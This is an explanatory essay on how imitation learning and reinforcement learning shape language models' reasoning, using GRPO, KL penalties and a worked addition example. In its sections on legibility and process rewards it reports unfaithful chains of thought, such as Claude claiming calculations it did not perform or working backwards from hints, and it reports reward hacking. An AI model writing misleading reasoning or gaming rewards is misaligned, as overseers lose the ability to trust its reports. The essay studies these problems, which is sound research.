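# Imitating Human Reasoning before Reinforcement Learning, or Reinforcement Learning Alone: How the Training Signal Shapes AI Systems

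## Background: learning from examples and learning from reward

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Nearly all of this training is either imitation learning or reinforcement learning (RL). In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce examples, most of them written by people. In RL, the model attempts a task itself, and the training procedure makes each attempt more or less likely depending on its score, called the reward. Most current systems learn by imitation first and then by RL.

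The balance between imitation and reward matters because recent models write a long working text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People read this text to check the answer and catch misbehaviour. That works only if the text accurately describes what the model is doing and a person can follow that process. Imitation and reward affect these two conditions quite differently, as the sum 36 + 59 = 95 illustrates.

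### Learning from examples

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, a training text might contain the line "36 + 59 = 95", where for simplicity each number is a single token. After the equals sign, a model early in training might give "95" a probability of 0.2, "85" a probability of 0.15, and spread the rest over other tokens. The training procedure computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. Here the loss is about 1.61. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. When the model gives "95" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

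Pretraining, the first and largest stage, means doing this at every position in an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, which both started from a pretrained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the paper's supplementary information, that base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Text like that includes sums written without explanation, sums worked step by step, sums explained for children, and sums with wrong answers.

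Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a much smaller set of chosen examples. For reasoning, an example is a worked solution: "Add the units: 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5 and carry 1. Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95." The model is trained to predict the steps as well as the answer. After "Write 5 and", the loss is low only if the model assigns a high probability to "carry".

These solutions can also come from another model. In distillation, one model produces the examples and another imitates them. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that a larger model had generated. If the larger model adds 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, the smaller one learns to do the same. Distillation is therefore imitation, but not necessarily of people, and the smaller model copies whatever changes RL made to the larger model's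 habits.

In all three cases, the loss compares the model's predictions with an example, word by word, regardless of whether the example is right. Training on a worksheet containing "36 + 59 = 85" makes the model more likely to answer "85", although the correct answer is 95. The model also gets no credit for a correct solution that differs from the example. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of "carry" leaves less for the other words that could have appeared there. Finally, the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so any internal computation that produces the same probabilities gets the same loss.

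### Learning from reward

In RL with an outcome reward, nobody supplies a worked solution. The model receives the question and writes its own answer, picking each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers vary between attempts. A small program then extracts the final number. If the number is 95, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Guo and colleagues used this scheme on 26,000 mathematics questions. They left out proofs because checking a proof automatically is hard. They also rewarded the model for putting its working between designated tags, whatever the working contained.

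DeepSeek-R1 was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced. "Policy" is the RL term for a model viewed as a rule for choosing what to write next. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with the average reward from several attempts at the same question.

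One step goes as follows. The model samples a group of attempts, say four. (DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so 512 per step.) The program scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each attempt its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

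With three right answers out of four, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43.

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 95 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 36 + 60 = 96; 96 − 1 = 95 | 95 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 30 + 50 = 70; 6 + 9 = 25; 70 + 25 = 95 | 95 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5; 3 + 5 = 8 | 85 | 0 | −1.73 |

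Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that every token of A, B and C becomes more likely in its place, and every token of D less likely. Each token gets the advantage of the whole attempt, which is crude because correct and incorrect steps in the same attempt are pushed in the same direction. Attempt C contains two errors that happen to cancel, and its "6 + 9 = 25" gets the same upward push as the correct carrying in A. Attempt D starts correctly, but its "6 + 9 = 15" becomes less likely along with the forgotten carry. C's errors would not cancel on most other sums, so practice over many problems works against them, but nothing within this step distinguishes C from A. If B had opened with a pointless phrase, that phrase would have become more likely too. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* similarly explains useless patterns in chains of thought as text that accompanied high reward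 without contributing to it.

The full objective has two brakes on it:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here ρ is the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, an earlier version of the model. If the reference writes ordinary English, the penalty pushes the model toward ordinary English, more strongly when β is larger. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty was weak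 and the reference changed as the model trained.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success on a hard question a large weight. If a fraction *p* of the attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*). One success in sixteen therefore gets +3.87, while each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26. When all sixteen attempts succeed, or all fail, the rewards are identical and there is nothing to learn from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the division as a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Some later researchers proposed dropping the division, although rare successes on hard questions then count for less.

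An outcome reward cannot distinguish one route to 95 from another, with or without the division, but a process reward can, at least in principle. Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which a second model scored each step of the working, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. A false step such as "6 + 9 = 25" could then lower the advantage of its tokens. The method depends on how well the scoring model judges steps, and Guo and colleagues avoided such models for reasoning tasks because they had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

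Supervised training compares each word with the example, even if the example is wrong, while an outcome reward scores only the result. Attempt B would therefore be a mismatch under imitation of the schoolbook solution but a full success under RL.

### Three things that "legible" can mean

People who call a model's reasoning legible may mean that the text is readable, that it reflects what actually determined the answer (which researchers call faithfulness), or that a competent person could follow and check the problem-solving strategy step by step. Reasoning can have any two of these properties without the third.

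A chain of thought can be faithful and still be unreadable to the user. Suppose an English speaker asks a model for 36 + 59. The model carries the 1, as taught in primary school, and relies on each step it writes, but it writes them all in Chinese, which this user can't read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rates legibility, or readability, from 0 to 4, and separately rates coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. A chain of thought in a language other than the user's scores 0 for legibility, but can still score 4 for coverage if a translation would supply every step. The paper doesn't score faithfulness, on the grounds that nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly.

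Unreadable text from real models is rarely this simple. In a discussion of chains of thought, *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes strings that OpenAI's model o3 produced, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A translator would not help much with these. One explanation in that discussion is language drift, in which the model's use of words changed gradually because nothing in training held it to a humanlike style. If so, we can infer little about the model's strategy from the oddity of its text.

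A model's explanation can read well and still be unfaithful to how it reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When the model does this without written steps, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes a different method, carrying the 1. It does so even though a person could easily follow the method it used (the answer is somewhere in the nineties and ends in 5).

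Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, offers a likely reason. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. This is another example of the gap in the imitation loss. Training shaped the words of the explanation and the correctness of the sum, but nothing linked the two.

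This example is limited evidence because the model gave its explanation after its answer. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps might well have determined the result. But the same researchers also found unfaithful text in the working that Claude wrote before an answer. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When the question included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find the intermediate step described in the text inside the network. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one.

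The strategy itself can also be the obstacle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) studies addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The network represents a number as positions on several circles, one each for the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and it adds on all the circles in parallel. For 36 + 59, the remainders are 1, 0, 5 and 95, which together identify 95. The circle for 100 would be enough on its own if it were precise, but Goodfire's researchers suspect that the smaller circles help distinguish close neighbours such as 94 and 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier found a related method in three mid-sized models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025).

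A complete printout of the multiplications that the network performs on the way to 95, in plain decimal numbers, would be readable and completely faithful. But a reader could check every multiplication and still have no idea why the procedure adds, so the strategy would remain illegible. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, redescribed the same computation in terms of circles, a description that a person with some mathematics can follow. Whether a strategy is legible therefore depends partly on the available description and on who is reading. Llama was trained mainly to predict text, and it learned to add on circles without needing a reward for correct sums.

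Anyone who monitors a model needs this distinction to judge how far to trust a reassuring result. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats readable text and faithful text as separate links in a chain, and lists three ways faithfulness can fail. The model may settle on 95 first and write a justification afterwards. It may need the text to do further computation that the words do not reflect. Or the choice and order of the words may carry hidden content. No single test catches all three. The paper also discusses monitorability, the degree to which an observer can predict facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It cites Google DeepMind's recent assessment of its Gemini 4 Argon, which found the model's chain of thought legible and informative but described its monitorability as more challenging than that of earlier models.

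### Two things that "pure reinforcement learning" can mean

People use the phrase "pure RL" for two very different procedures. In RL from scratch, the network starts with random weights and learns from reward alone, with no human examples at any stage. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, by playing against itself. In RL without demonstrations, developers apply RL directly to a pretrained language model, skipping the supervised reasoning examples that would usually come in between. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, and Guo and colleagues use "pure reinforcement learning" in this second sense.

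A model of the latter kind has already imitated vast amounts of human reasoning. In its supplementary information, the DeepSeek team describes the pretraining data as rich in mathematics and code, and acknowledges that the base model had been exposed to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the team, this exposure lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, and RL then finds and strengthens the good ones. That account is hard to reconcile with the same document's description of DeepSeek-R1-Zero as exploring "independent of human priors". The model was trained without a curated set of worked solutions, which is a much smaller omission than training without human priors.

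GRPO can learn only when some attempts score better than others, so the model had to imitate human text first. A randomly initialised network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write any particular three-token answer about once in 10<sup>15</sup> tries. Every group of attempts at 36 + 59 would score all zeros, every advantage would be zero, and training would never begin. (In Go, by contrast, even two random players produce a winner.) DeepSeek-V3-Base already got 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, before any RL, so there were successes to reinforce from the start. Results from DeepSeek-R1-Zero are therefore evidence about what reward does to habits that came from human text, not about what a language model would invent with no human text at all.

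Researchers draw three different conclusions from this. Some hold that imitation keeps reasoning legible, because a model that learned its methods from people will mostly keep using them. Others expect reward to make reasoning less legible, first in the text and perhaps later in the strategies, unless some part of training preserves legibility. A third group, including Guo and colleagues, sees human examples as a limit to move beyond, because a model that only copies people cannot discover better ways of reasoning than theirs.

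## How a reward selects among strategies: a worked example

These views disagree about what reward does to habits that a model learned by imitation. A small calculation helps show where they differ. In it, a rare strategy that earns only slightly more reward can replace a common one. Whether it does depends mostly on how its reward advantage compares with the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

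Suppose a model adds long numbers in one of three ways. Careful carrying, a legible strategy, is the schoolbook method done correctly. Careless carrying is the same method without the carries, so it gives the right answer only when there is nothing to carry. The opaque method is one nobody can follow, and it is right slightly more often than careful carrying.

| Strategy | Share of attempts before RL | Success rate |
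|---|---|---|
| Careful carrying | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Careless carrying | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Opaque method | 0.01 | 0.95 |

These numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. They give the model an accuracy of about 42% before RL.

### The best trade-off between reward and staying close

Write *q* for a strategy's share before RL, *p* for its share afterwards, *r* for its average reward (here, its success rate), and *b* for the strength of the KL penalty, which appeared as β in the GRPO objective. Training then tries to maximise

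$$J = \sum_i p_i r_i - b \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is largest when the model shifts to strategies it rarely used before. The divergence would be ln(1/0.30), or 1.2, if the model always used careful carrying, and ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, if it always used the opaque method. At *b* = 0.1, careful carrying alone scores 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78, and the opaque method alone scores 0.95 − 0.46 = 0.49. At *b* = 0.01, the penalties are a tenth as large, and the opaque method scores higher, 0.90 to 0.89.

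A mixture does better than either. At the best mixture, moving a sliver of probability from one strategy to another cannot raise *J*, so an extra sliver must be worth the same everywhere. Its worth is the derivative of *J* with respect to *p<sub>i</sub>*, which is *r<sub>i</sub>* − *b*(ln(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*) + 1). Setting this equal to the same constant for every strategy and solving for *p<sub>i</sub>* gives

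$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/b}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the shares sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that there is only one optimum: any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly *b* times its KL divergence from this one.

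Dymetman traces the objective to control theory of the 2000s. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule for language models. The original shares are the prior, the factor *e*<sup>*r*/*b*</sup> serves as the evidence, and the new shares are the posterior. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human ratings or from an answer checker, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

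Dividing one strategy's share by another's removes *Z*:

$$\frac{p_{\text{opaque}}}{p_{\text{careful}}} = \frac{0.01}{0.30}\, e^{(0.95-0.90)/b} = \frac{1}{30}\, e^{0.05/b}$$

The opaque method starts out 30 times rarer, so it becomes the more common one only if *e*<sup>0.05/*b*</sup> exceeds 30, which requires *b* to be below 0.05/ln 30, or about 0.015.

### Changing one number at a time

| Setting | Careful | Careless | Opaque | Accuracy |
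|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 69% | 1% | 42% |
| *b* = 0.1 | 94.6% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 90% |
| *b* = 0.01 | 16.8% | 0% | 83.2% | 94% |
| *b* = 0.1, equal starting shares | 37.7% | 0.03% | 62.2% | 93% |
| *b* = 0.1, seven rounds with resets | 47.5% | 0% | 52.5% | 93% |
| *b* = 0.1, length cost of 0.1 on careful carrying | 86.6% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 90% |

At *b* = 0.1, accuracy more than doubles, almost entirely because the model now carries correctly. Weakening the penalty to 0.01 adds only four more points, but the model then uses the opaque method on most attempts. In this example, most of the benefit of RL comes from using a familiar method correctly, and legibility is lost in gaining the last few points.

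With the penalty strength *b* set to 0.04, as for DeepSeekMath, the opaque method would stay at about 10%. With the 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it would rise to nearly 100% if training reached the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this arithmetic explains the loss of variety often seen after RL. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so even a perfect optimiser would concentrate on one kind of solution when *b* is small.

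A strong penalty also makes it harder for the model to unlearn its mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) raised the penalty coefficient as high as 0.3 on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. On one task, PantryPlan, the model kept its varied solutions and found at least one correct answer in eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On another, MathIR, that figure was only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for an alternative that replayed correct solutions found earlier in training. The starting model's solutions had been unusually diverse on PantryPlan, so the penalty had useful variety to preserve.

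**Starting shares.** Equal shares roughly represent a start without human examples, and the opaque method then gets 62% even at *b* = 0.1. Human examples protected careful carrying only by making it common. This protection grows slowly as the opaque method's starting share shrinks, because the crossover depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio. If the opaque method began at 0.1% instead of 1%, the crossover would fall only from 0.015 to about 0.009. Doubling the opaque method's reward advantage would double the crossover.

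A strategy with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero to ordinary text, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a rare enough solution is effectively invisible. If its probability is *s*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A strategy with a 1% share appears in about 15% of groups of sixteen attempts. A one-in-a-million strategy has about a 0.05% chance of appearing in a step of 512 attempts, and training cannot reinforce it until it appears.

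**Reference resets.** Developers might train to the optimum at *b* = 0.1, make the result the new reference, and repeat. Each round multiplies the ratio of the opaque method to careful carrying by *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65. The opaque method's share rises from 1% to 5%, 8%, 13%, 20%, 29%, 40% and then 52%, so it overtakes careful carrying in the seventh round. Seven rounds at *b* = 0.1 give exactly the same result as one round at *b* = 0.1/7. A penalty that looks moderate in each round can therefore be weak over training as a whole, which matters because DeepSeek's developers, among others, update the reference periodically.

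Longer training has a similar effect, even without a penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to concentrate comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL term opposes it. The paper finds that, under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate. After a time *t*, the ratio follows the formula above, with 1/*t* in place of *b*, so stopping early acts like a penalty. This fits an observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance.

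**Length penalties.** Carrying takes many written steps. If developers penalise this length by subtracting 0.1 from carrying's reward, the opaque method's advantage grows from 0.05, its lead in accuracy, to 0.15, and the crossover moves from 0.015 to about 0.044. The opaque method could then earn more reward even if it were slightly less accurate. A length penalty may also be unintentional. PPO adds up its KL penalty token by token, which may implicitly penalise long answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

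### Single attempts and whole strategies

The example treats a strategy's success rate as its reward, which is reasonable if the model must choose a method for a whole class of sums and cannot tell in advance where the method will fail. The formula gives a different result for individual attempts at one question, because each attempt is either right or wrong and all the right ones get the same factor, *e*<sup>1/*b*</sup>.

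As *b* shrinks, the optimum in this case approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong attempts removed and everything else kept in proportion. Here that is about 65% careful carrying, 33% careless carrying that happened to come out right, and 2% opaque. The opaque method never becomes the most common, however weak the penalty. It has an advantage in the main example because it works on sums where careful carrying fails, and the model can't tell beforehand which sums those are. Real training falls between these cases, since a model can partly predict which method will suit a question.

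### Drift: when the reward makes no difference

Differences that don't affect reward persist in the filtered model. Suppose the model writes "carry 1" in 99 attempts out of 100 and "hoist 1" in the other, and gets the sum right equally often with both. The factor *e*<sup>*r*/*b*</sup> is the same for both wordings, so at the optimum the ratio is still 99 to 1. Reward therefore doesn't move the model away from ordinary language, or back toward it if it drifts.

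Actual training uses small samples, though, so the ratio can change by chance. If "hoist" happens to appear in an unusually large share of the successful attempts in one batch, GRPO will make it more likely. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses this with equations like those that biologists use for genes with no effect on survival. GRPO does not systematically favour one equally correct solution over another, but sampling noise eventually lets a few take over. Since the expected share of "hoist" stays at 1%, it would win about one time in a hundred if the process ran until only one word remained. A model makes thousands of small choices of wording, so some odd ones should win even though each is unlikely to.

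A KL penalty pulls wording back toward the reference, but once the reference is reset, the drifted usage becomes the new standard. The pull also depends on the kind of penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a penalty that compares only the total shares of good and bad answers with the reference does not pull the relative shares of the good answers back toward it.

Repeating the training run should help distinguish selection from drift. If "hoist" spreads because it shortens answers under a length penalty, that is selection, and repeated runs should tend toward the same word, whereas drift should produce different oddities in different runs.

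### How far reinforcement learning moves real models

Measurements on real models partly support the picture of RL as reweighting. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two RL-trained versions of it. The team compared the models' next-token probabilities at every position in text that the RL models had written. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, the more constrained version, and at more than 83% for DAPO, which was trained without a KL penalty. Where they had changed substantially, the RL model's most probable token was usually already among the base model's top three.

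Those few changes produced most of the gain in accuracy. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the researchers had the base model write the answers but substituted SimpleRL's tokens where the two models disagreed strongly. About 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which is SimpleRL's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of SimpleRL's answers lowered accuracy back to 8%. Reproducing DAPO's larger gains took more substitutions, 280 per answer.

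The strategies may have changed a lot even though the text changed little on average. The differences were largest near the beginning of answers, where a model settles on an approach. In the worked example, raising the opaque method from 1% to 83% amounts to a KL divergence of about 3.6, and a model could make that whole change at the solution's first token. Given that token, the probabilities of all later tokens could stay the same.

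Even without an explicit penalty, RL tends to stay fairly close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO with no KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning. For the same performance on the new task, RL changed the model less and did less damage to its other abilities. This is because RL can only reweight what the model already writes, while supervised examples can pull it toward text it would hardly ever produce. In an idealised setting with right-or-wrong rewards, the researchers prove that RL converges to the fully successful policy closest to the original.

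This tie-breaking rule favours careful carrying over an equally good opaque method, but it does not outweigh a five-point advantage. It also does not make imitation inherently disruptive. In a toy image task where many labelings counted as correct, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the labeling closest to the original model. Supervised training on that labeling preserved earlier abilities better than RL did. How far imitation moves a model from its base depends on the examples it imitates, and a model that has moved far may still reason much as people do.

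### Where the formula and real training part

The formula lets each strategy's share change independently, but a neural network stores all the strategies in the same weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines a strategy as a group of solutions that training updates strengthen or weaken together. In its test on mathematics problems, reinforcing one solution strengthened others that used the same method, but had little effect on solutions that used different methods, or weakened them. Careful and careless carrying share nearly every step, so rewarding one could help sustain the other for a while. The network could also generalise the opaque method to problems where that method had never earned a reward.

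A network may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture. Dymetman gives a small example in which three of five outputs are valid. One candidate policy keeps nearly the right proportions and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher, so the model loses variety that the exact optimum would have kept. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then drop abruptly in several kinds of RL run, including some with a KL penalty, and attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies. Such a drop cannot happen in the formula, because weakening the penalty there never lowers average reward.

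Exploration slows rare strategies down, which here favours the legible one. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives that, when plain gradient ascent changes the weights of a mixture, the push on each strategy is its current share times its reward above the average. At the start of the example, the push is 0.30 × 0.48 for careful carrying and 0.01 × 0.53 for the opaque method, which is about 27 times smaller. The opaque method would lose ground at first despite its higher success rate, and a developer who stopped training at that point might never learn that it had an advantage.

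Finally, a real strategy can be partly legible and partly opaque. A model might write out the carrying but find one digit by an internal shortcut, so that its written working would still look mostly like schoolbook addition. Suppose this hybrid succeeds 94% of the time and starts with 5% of attempts, taken from careless carrying's share. At *b* = 0.01, the hybrid ends up with about 60% of attempts, the opaque method with 33% and careful carrying with 7%. The hybrid gets the largest share because it is nearly as accurate as the opaque method and started out five times as common.

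## The view that imitation keeps reasoning legible

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models owe most of their abilities to imitation. He compared RL to an elephant in a room that also contains Mount Everest, which stands for imitation. He agrees that RL is useful, since companies would hardly pay for it otherwise, but claims that it adjusts the huge stock of knowledge and methods a model learned by imitation without replacing much of it. If he is right, we should expect legible reasoning, because a model that learned to think from human text will mostly keep reasoning the way people do in writing.

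### How much each kind of training teaches

Imitation gives a model something to learn at every token. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.5, seeing that token supplies one bit of information (−log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 = 1), so a document of 10,000 such tokens supplies 10,000 bits. An outcome reward comes only once per attempt. If it only marks the attempt right or wrong, it supplies at most one bit, however long the attempt, and only about a third of a bit if one attempt in sixteen succeeds. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, RL would supply about a ten-thousandth as much information per token. Byrnes gives a similar figure, estimating that RL may supply only 0.01% of the information even if it uses half of the computing power.

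He adds that RL should then account for about 0.01% of the change in the weights, unless the two stages use very different learning rates. That step is weaker, because in GRPO one verdict changes the probability of every token in the attempt, so a single bit can move the weights about as much as a whole document. The Qwen team's finding that RL left most next-token probabilities almost unchanged supports his claim better, although the few changes produced most of the gain in accuracy.

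Byrnes also compares the two stages by "bits of selection", which count how many times training doubles the chance of success. In his made-up example, a random network would complete a task with probability 10<sup>−100</sup>. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%:

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} = 97\log_2 10 \approx 322 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.001} = \log_2 900 \approx 10$$

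By this count, imitation accounts for 97% of the improvement. But most of the 322 bits rule out gibberish, and any task with a long answer will produce a large number. A user would barely notice the improvement from 10<sup>−100</sup> to one success in a thousand, whereas the last ten bits turn a useless tool into a good one. Byrnes accepts this. The count is also little evidence that reasoning stays legible. In the worked example of the three ways to add, the opaque method's rise from 1% to 83% of attempts takes only 6.4 bits, so RL's small share would be enough for a nearly complete change of strategy.

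RL's share also grows with the length of the task. Suppose a problem needs twenty correct steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time, a gain of 65 bits. Byrnes uses a case like this to argue that RL can make a hopeless problem solvable without teaching any new approach, because the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take. (A random network's chances shrink with every added step too, so he thinks imitation would still come out far ahead.)

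On this view, models learn from human text how to take reasoning steps, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption, and learn from RL when to take them. Byrnes draws on interpretability work by Neel Nanda and coauthors, who concluded that RL mainly taught models to coordinate mechanisms they already had, while distillation gave them new ones. He also cites experiments in which pretrained models solved the same problems as their RL-trained versions when given enough tries, though he warns that all this work used older, open models.

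A reader asked Byrnes why companies would spend a fifth or more of their computing power on RL if it is so inefficient. He replied that RL makes a small but very valuable change, and that companies use imitation for the same purpose when they can, by distilling a model that already reasons well. But if they want a model better than any that exists, they have none to distil. Another reader pointed to diminishing returns from pretraining. When a tenfold increase removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable loss, even an inefficient alternative can be a better use of additional computing power.

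### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

Public estimates of how computing power is split between pretraining and RL vary widely and have little evidence behind them. Byrnes first suggested that RL might take more than half, then revised this to about 20% and said he had no reliable source. According to a comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, xAI's Grok 4 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5 used almost as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by a technology vendor, reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more computing power for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than had been used to pretrain the base model. The article generalises this to the leading labs, but one specialised coding model is not enough evidence for that claim.

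*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a position close to Byrnes's. It describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The post also reports the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models on a fixed set of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss here is the average of −ln *p*, so these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

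Pretraining loss has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Whether or not that explanation is right, imitation is still improving while RL grows, so we can't conclude from a larger RL budget alone that the balance of influence has shifted.

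But pretraining loss cannot register what RL adds, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the number does not depend on the RL stage at all. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the reply, sets the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

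| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost identical losses, yet o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to RL. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of RL on existing models.

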